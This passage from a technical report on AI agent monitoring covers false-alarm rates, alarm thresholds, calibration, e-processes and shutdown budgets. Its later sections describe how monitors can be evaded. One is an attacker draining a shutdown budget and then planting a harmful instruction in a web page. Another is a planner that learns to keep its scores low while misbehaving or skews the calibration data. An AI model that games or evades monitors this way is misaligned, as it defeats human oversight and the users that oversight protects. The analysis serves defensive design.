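They also calculated when stopping a robot and starting again is better than letting it continue. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it stopped no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs. One real monitor, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, did worse than never intervening. These limits are low partly because failures in the tests only wasted time, whereas a false alarm required a reset and another attempt. If a failing robot could injure someone, a much higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable.

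For agents that work with text and tools, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would raise the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent partway through a task often disrupts it.

### Operators who ignore alarms

False shutdowns can become more harmful as they accumulate, because people start to distrust the monitor. Axelsson expected that security staff would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were true, even when they had time to investigate each one. Ye warns that operators in industrial plants may respond to frequent spurious trips by bypassing the safety function, sometimes permanently. The system then misses every fault the function could have caught.

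Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to frequent requests for approval. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but real users approve 97% of permission requests.

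If operators review every alarm, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of faults they stop. Suppose a high threshold raises 40 alarms, 6 of them true, and a low one raises 1,009 alarms, 9 of them true. If operators respond correctly to 17% of the true alarms with the high threshold and 5% with the low one, they stop about one fault with the high threshold and fewer than half as many with the low one.

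An automatic halt avoids this problem as long as nobody disables it. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Most of its false alarms cause only one retry, but three blocks in a row or 20 in a session return the user to manual approval, where testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

### Inaccurate fault probabilities

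The cost rule also needs calibrated probabilities. For example, 1% of the cases to which the monitor assigns a 1% fault probability should be faulty. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on alarms in computer security centres, calibrates the probabilities before applying the cost threshold.

A monitor trained on equal numbers of healthy and faulty examples will greatly overestimate the risk when faults are rare. Elkan shows how to correct for this. In the million-step example, the odds of a fault before any alarm are about 1 to 100,000, compared with 1 to 1 in training. If the monitor gives a fault probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, dividing the odds by 100,000 gives a corrected probability of about 0.1%. This is below the alarm threshold of 1%, so the system should leave the component running. The correction assumes that only the proportion of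 faulty examples has changed since training, so it would not help with a new kind of fault.

Vasudev and colleagues also adjusted their monitor's probabilities, which roughly halved the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates for two of the three agents they tested. The remaining gap was about 14 to 15 percentage points, large enough to make a 1% threshold almost meaningless. An adjustment based mainly on question-answering tasks made the monitor intervene too rarely on a set of household tasks.

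Designers can avoid relying on the monitor's stated probabilities by choosing the score threshold that led to the least total harm from false alarms and missed detections on past cases. This works even if the monitor only ranks cases correctly, but the results may not carry over to new cases. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector with a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks caught only 68% in the final test.

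When faults are rare, designers also have little data for choosing a threshold. If a million steps produce nine true alarms, the long-run average could plausibly be from 4 to 17 per million steps. Halting on every alarm would then become worthwhile at some value of *L* between about 60 and 240 times *C*, so designers who estimate *L* at 150 times *C* couldn't yet tell whether it was worthwhile.

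## Limits on the number and total cost of false shutdowns

Even a low false-alarm rate leads to many false shutdowns if a monitor checks a component often enough. If the rate is 0.1% per step and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false shutdown in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 steps. To reduce the chance over 1,000 steps to 5%, designers would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 19,500 steps.

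In practice, false alarms often come in clusters, for example when one strange document makes ten steps in a row look abnormal. If a monitor averaged one false alarm per 1,000 steps and its false alarms always came in clusters of ten, the chance of having any in 1,000 steps would be about 10%. That is lower than if the alarms occurred independently, but the expected number would still be one. Designers must therefore decide whether to limit the chance of any false shutdown, the number of false shutdowns or the total loss they cause.

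### Thresholds set from healthy runs

Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate per case. Designers collect scores from *n* healthy cases that they did not use to build the monitor, then choose a threshold that only *k* of those scores exceed. Suppose a new healthy case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. Its score can then take any rank with equal probability, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is among the *k* + 1 highest. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most

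(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

With 99 healthy cases and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 4. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 healthy cases. With fewer cases, even a threshold at the highest healthy score is too low to guarantee the limit.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of healthy cases that designers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set. If many teams each collected 99 cases and used *k* = 4, their false-alarm rates would average 5%, but about 44% of the teams would have rates above 5%, and about 9% would have rates above 8%.

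A stronger guarantee keeps the false shutdown rate below a limit *α* for all but a share *δ* of possible sets of healthy cases. Each set must contain enough cases, *n*, that (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*. If *δ* is 5%, *n* must be at least 59 for a limit of 5% and at least 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

For an agent, the limit on false shutdowns can apply to a whole run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest score in each healthy run and sets the threshold from those maximums. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes the same approach for robots. The limit then covers all the steps of a run together, however many there are and however closely their scores are related. But with a limit of 5% per run, a research assistant that completes 100 healthy runs a week could still have five false shutdowns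 a week.

Limiting false shutdowns does not limit missed faults, which depend on how informative the monitor's score is. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated monitors for step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a separate model to score each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half. Huang and colleagues set a limit of 10%, and 25 of their 48 trained monitors stayed within it by raising no alarms in the test.

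### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

An e-process is a running score of the evidence that a component is faulty. It can't be negative, and if the component is healthy, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. Suppose 10% of a healthy planner's searches return nothing, compared with 40% for a faulty planner. The score starts at 1. Each empty search multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each successful search multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. For a healthy planner, the average factor is

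0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a score ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. A monitor that halts the planner at a score of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of halting a healthy planner, however long it runs. The same limit applies to a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. If the chance of reaching £100 were more than 1%, the gambler could stop at £100 and have more than £1 on average, which is impossible in fair games.

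Four empty searches in a row bring the score from 1 to 256. If the planner is faulty from the start, the score takes roughly 15 steps to reach 100 and 22 to reach 1,000, so making the limit ten times stricter delays detection by only about seven steps.

Faults that begin later take longer to detect, because the score shrinks while the planner is healthy. After 100 healthy steps, the score is typically below a billionth and takes nearly 90 faulty steps to reach 100. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) reduces this delay by combining scores that start at every possible step, with weights that add up to at most 1. If the score that starts at step *s* has weight 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)), a fault that begins at step 101 takes about 45 steps to detect, and one that begins at step 1,001 takes about 59.

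The example assumes that designers know how often healthy and faulty planners' searches fail. In practice they have to estimate these rates, and Ville's inequality doesn't account for errors in the estimates. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a variant of Ville's threshold on a question-answering agent, using estimated probabilities and a false-alarm limit of 40% per run. The variant raised false alarms on 41% of successful runs. When they set the threshold from healthy runs, the false-alarm rate was 31%, and the monitor caught 78% of failures. A system that halts components would need a much lower limit. Schirmer and colleagues found that one e-process monitor exceeded its limit at both 5% and 10% when it checked a small model's solutions.

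A false alarm about a signal is also different from a wrong decision to halt. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a monitor that ends a model's reasoning when a signal starts to drift. Ville's inequality limits the chance of an alarm when the signal isn't drifting, but it doesn't limit the chance that stopping early produces a wrong answer.

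### How often false alarms recur and how long they last

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector reacts faster to faults that start late because its sum can't fall below zero. However, even a healthy component will usually trigger a false alarm if it runs long enough. Designers can limit how often this happens by setting a minimum average run length, which is the expected number of steps before the first false alarm.

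In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo turn the e-process into a CUSUM by raising any score below 1 to 1 before multiplying it by the next factor. They prove that a threshold of *A* gives an average run length of at least *A*, even if the steps aren't independent. With a threshold of 10,000, the monitor in the planner example would need about 30 steps to detect a fault, however late the fault began.

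They also applied a related method to the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

A monitor can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. For example, a monitor that has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm at step 1, and otherwise raises one at step 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000 steps but halts half of all healthy components immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, therefore also requires the chance of a false alarm by step *n* to be at most *n*/*A*. If *A* is 20,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 steps is at most 5%. The detectors that Shin and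 colleagues introduced also satisfy this condition.

How long a false alarm lasts also matters. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measure a detector by three quantities:

- Detection time is how long it takes to suspect a crashed component permanently.
- Mistake recurrence time is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
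- Mistake duration is how long a false suspicion lasts.

If a detector's mistakes about a healthy component recur every *M* minutes on average and last *D* minutes on average, the detector is right about that component 1 − *D*/*M* of the time. A detector that wrongly suspects the retriever for 4 minutes in every 16 is right 75% of the time, and so is one that wrongly suspects it for 1 minute in every 4. The second makes four times as many mistakes, which is worse if every halt interrupts a search.

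Chen and colleagues show how to choose settings that meet requirements on all three quantities. In their example, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds and, on average, make at most one mistake a month and correct it within a minute. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. Their method has the component send a signal every 9.97 seconds and the detector wait 20.03 seconds before treating that signal as overdue.

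By then, the component has also sent two later signals, either of which would show that it is running. The detector makes a mistake only if all three signals are missing. The first two are each missing about 1% of the time, and the third about 2%, because the component sent it only 0.09 seconds earlier. All three are missing about once in 480,000 checks, or once every 55 days. This calculation assumes the network loses messages independently. If a brief outage blocked all three, mistakes could be much more frequent.

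False suspicions interrupt fewer tasks when they come in clusters than when they are evenly spaced. If the periods between them alternate between one hour and nine hours, the average period is five hours. A task that starts at a random moment is nine times as likely to start in a long period as in a short one, so it has on average 4.1 hours before the next interruption. If every period lasted five hours, it would have on average 2.5 hours.

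### Limiting requests for help

A component can also halt itself and ask a person what to do. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learning programs that must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know" and then receive the right answer. For some problems, the number of "I don't know" outputs has a fixed limit, however long the program runs.

Suppose the right rule is one of *H* possible rules. The program answers if all the remaining rules agree and asks for the correct answer if they don't. Every reply eliminates at least one rule, so the program asks at most *H* − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one customer, who starts fights, is there without another, who prevents them. With ten customers, there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a program using this method needs at most 89 requests. A program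 that memorised the outcome for every group of customers could need 1,024.

Other problems need far more requests. Li and colleagues' method may need 738 observations to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Suppose the research assistant has to learn which of 40 conditions must all hold before it may send an e-mail. A program that can guess learns this with at most 41 mistakes, but one that must avoid mistakes may need around a million requests, because it can't safely guess "no" when unsure.

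These limits cover all requests, including the ones that prevent a mistake, so they are stricter than a limit on false shutdowns. They also require the list of possible rules to include the right one. If it doesn't, the number of requests can still be limited, but the answers may be wrong.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that can ask a person for help to avoid irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, a catastrophe is almost certain in a worst-case environment, even when the person could have avoided it. In their proof, the agent faces so many unrelated kinds of situation that it never asks about most of them.

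The result improves if advice for one situation also works in similar situations and the person's behaviour comes from a class that ordinary learning methods can learn. The agent asks for help when a situation is too far from those it has asked about. Both its rate of requests and its added risk of catastrophe, compared with the person's own risk, then approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows. If *d* numbers describe each situation, the number of requests grows in proportion to

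*T* to the power (4*d* + 1)/(4*d* + 2),

apart from constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this expression gives 100,000 requests when *d* is 1 and about 720,000 when *d* is 10. These worst-case figures are far too high for the research assistant, whose situations would take many more than ten numbers to describe. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but not that it will do so within a useful time.

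*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also perform well at a task, in environments where nobody resets them after a mistake. This guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions increases.

### From the number of shutdowns to their cost

Let *N* be the expected number of false shutdowns, *R* the average recovery time and *D* the average value of any other damage, both in minutes of the user's time. The expected loss is

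*N* × (*R* + *D*).

Suppose every monitor in the research assistant has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per check.

| Component | Checks per week | False shutdowns | Recovery and damage each | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 5,000 | 10 | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tool caller | 1,000 | 2 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Memory | 2,000 | 4 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Planner | 2,000 | 4 | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |

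The planner accounts for a fifth of the false shutdowns but more than two-thirds of the lost time. If it saved its state often enough to recover in 3 minutes, it would lose 12 minutes a week instead of 120.

The designers could instead accept the same amount of lost time and make the monitor more sensitive. With a 3-minute recovery, a false-alarm rate of 2% would cause 40 false shutdowns a week, which would again take up 120 minutes. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution and a fault raises them by three standard deviations, the monitor would catch 83% of faulty steps instead of 55%. But the user might find 40 interruptions a week intolerable and turn the monitor off, and the formula does not account for this.

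The same calculation gives a target for the average run length. To keep the planner from losing more than 15 minutes a week to false shutdowns, the designers can allow one every two weeks if recovery takes 30 minutes, or five a week if it takes 3 minutes. These rates require average run lengths of about 4,000 and 400 steps, respectively. At those settings, the CUSUM from the planner example takes about 27 and 19 steps to detect a fault, so recovering ten times as fast lets the monitor catch a fault about eight steps earlier.

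False shutdowns can cause losses other than recovery time. Sadhuka and colleagues used their monitor to end unpromising attempts at mathematics problems. In one setting, this cut token use to 84% of the original but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, because some of the attempts it ended would have succeeded. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a correct answer is worth compared with the computing it takes.

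The formula gives an average, not a maximum. If the planner's false shutdowns occur independently and average four a week, it will have eight or more in about one week in 20. At 30 minutes each, recovery will take at least four hours in those weeks.

### A fixed shutdown budget

Designers can cap the time lost to false shutdowns by limiting the number of shutdowns. If the planner can be halted at most five times a week and each halt loses at most 30 minutes, false shutdowns can't waste more than 150 minutes a week. Every halt has to count toward the limit because the monitor can't identify false ones when it makes them, although the system could stop counting a halt if later tests found a fault.

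Once the shutdown budget runs out, the planner has no protection for the rest of the week. If the planner averages four false shutdowns a week, it will use up the budget in about 37% of weeks even if no real fault occurs. The budget is also most likely to run out when many alarms come at once, which may be when something is seriously wrong.

An attacker who knows how to trigger the monitor could also use up the budget deliberately, even without knowing how to evade it. Five odd but harmless web pages might each trigger a halt, and a sixth page could then give the planner a harmful instruction that no monitor would stop.

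The system's behavior after the budget runs out therefore matters more than the budget's size. Two systems described earlier limit interruptions without leaving a component unprotected. An Erlang supervisor shuts down the components it manages after too many restarts, and Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after too many blocks. For the research assistant, a reasonable rule would be to remove the tool caller's permission to send e-mail and delete files until someone has reviewed the alarms. An attacker who used up the budget could then cause an inconvenience but couldn't disable the protection.

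Designers can make the budget harder to exhaust by counting all alarms from the same web page as one and by leaving alarms about irreversible actions out of the budget. With the second rule, the budget no longer caps the total loss, so the rule makes sense only if those alarms are rare or a missed fault would do much more harm than a false shutdown.

### When normal behaviour changes

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about normal behaviour, and the table shows how much the guarantees can weaken when those assumptions no longer hold. In the second and third rows, the planner is healthy but has started working on an obscure topic, where 25% of its searches return nothing, up from 10%.

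| Method | Guarantee or calculated rate | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | False alarms on at most 5% of healthy cases | 26%, if normally distributed scores rise by one standard deviation |
| E-process with a threshold of 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | A false alarm is certain in a long enough run |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 | Average run length of at least 10,000 steps | Fewer than 250 steps |
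| Detector with a signal every 9.97 seconds | One mistake in about 55 days | One in about 2.8 hours, if the network loses 10% of messages instead of 1% |
| Learner with 90 possible rules | At most 89 requests for help | It may never ask again and give wrong answers, if the rule changes after it has eliminated all the others |

Changes in the first four rows cause extra alarms, which designers can notice. The learner produces no extra alarms, because it has only one rule left and no other rule to compare it with.

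Designers can check whether a threshold still works by testing it on later healthy data. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) describes this for a particle detector at CERN, where the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it can be weeks apart. For monitors that read an agent's activations, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes fixing the threshold in advance and then checking how well it works in a new setting. Healthy scores don't always shift when the setting changes. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), the scores of robots' successful runs stayed similar on tasks absent from the calibration data.

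A monitor can also adjust its own threshold, raising it after each alarm and lowering it slightly after each step without one. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this keeps the long-run share of steps with alarms near its target however the scores change. But the threshold adjusts to faults as well as harmless changes, so the monitor becomes less sensitive to both.

Suppose *η* sets how far the threshold moves after an alarm. A fault that permanently raises the scores by *h* produces only about *h*/*η* extra alarms before the threshold adjusts to the higher scores. If *η* is 0.1 and the scores rise by 0.5, that is about five extra alarms. With the same *η*, a fault that raises the scores by a further 0.001 at every step adds alarms on only 1% of steps, however bad it eventually becomes.

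### Components that adapt to the monitor

A planner that learns to keep its scores low while misbehaving makes the monitor miss more faults, but the limit on false shutdowns still holds because it covers only healthy components. Designers can limit missed faults by applying the same conformal method to recorded faulty runs instead of healthy ones, but that limit fails once the planner's new faults no longer look like the recorded ones.

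Adaptation can also spoil the calibration data. If the planner takes unusual but harmless steps while the designers record healthy runs, the threshold will be too high from the start. The formula would still give a valid limit on false alarms for runs like those, and the monitor would stay well within it because it would hardly ever raise an alarm.

Limits on requests for help have a similar weakness, since they apply only to a learner that asks whenever it is unsure. If training penalises the planner for interrupting the user, it may learn to guess instead. Fewer requests would then look like growing competence, so the designers would also have to check a sample of the decisions it made without asking.
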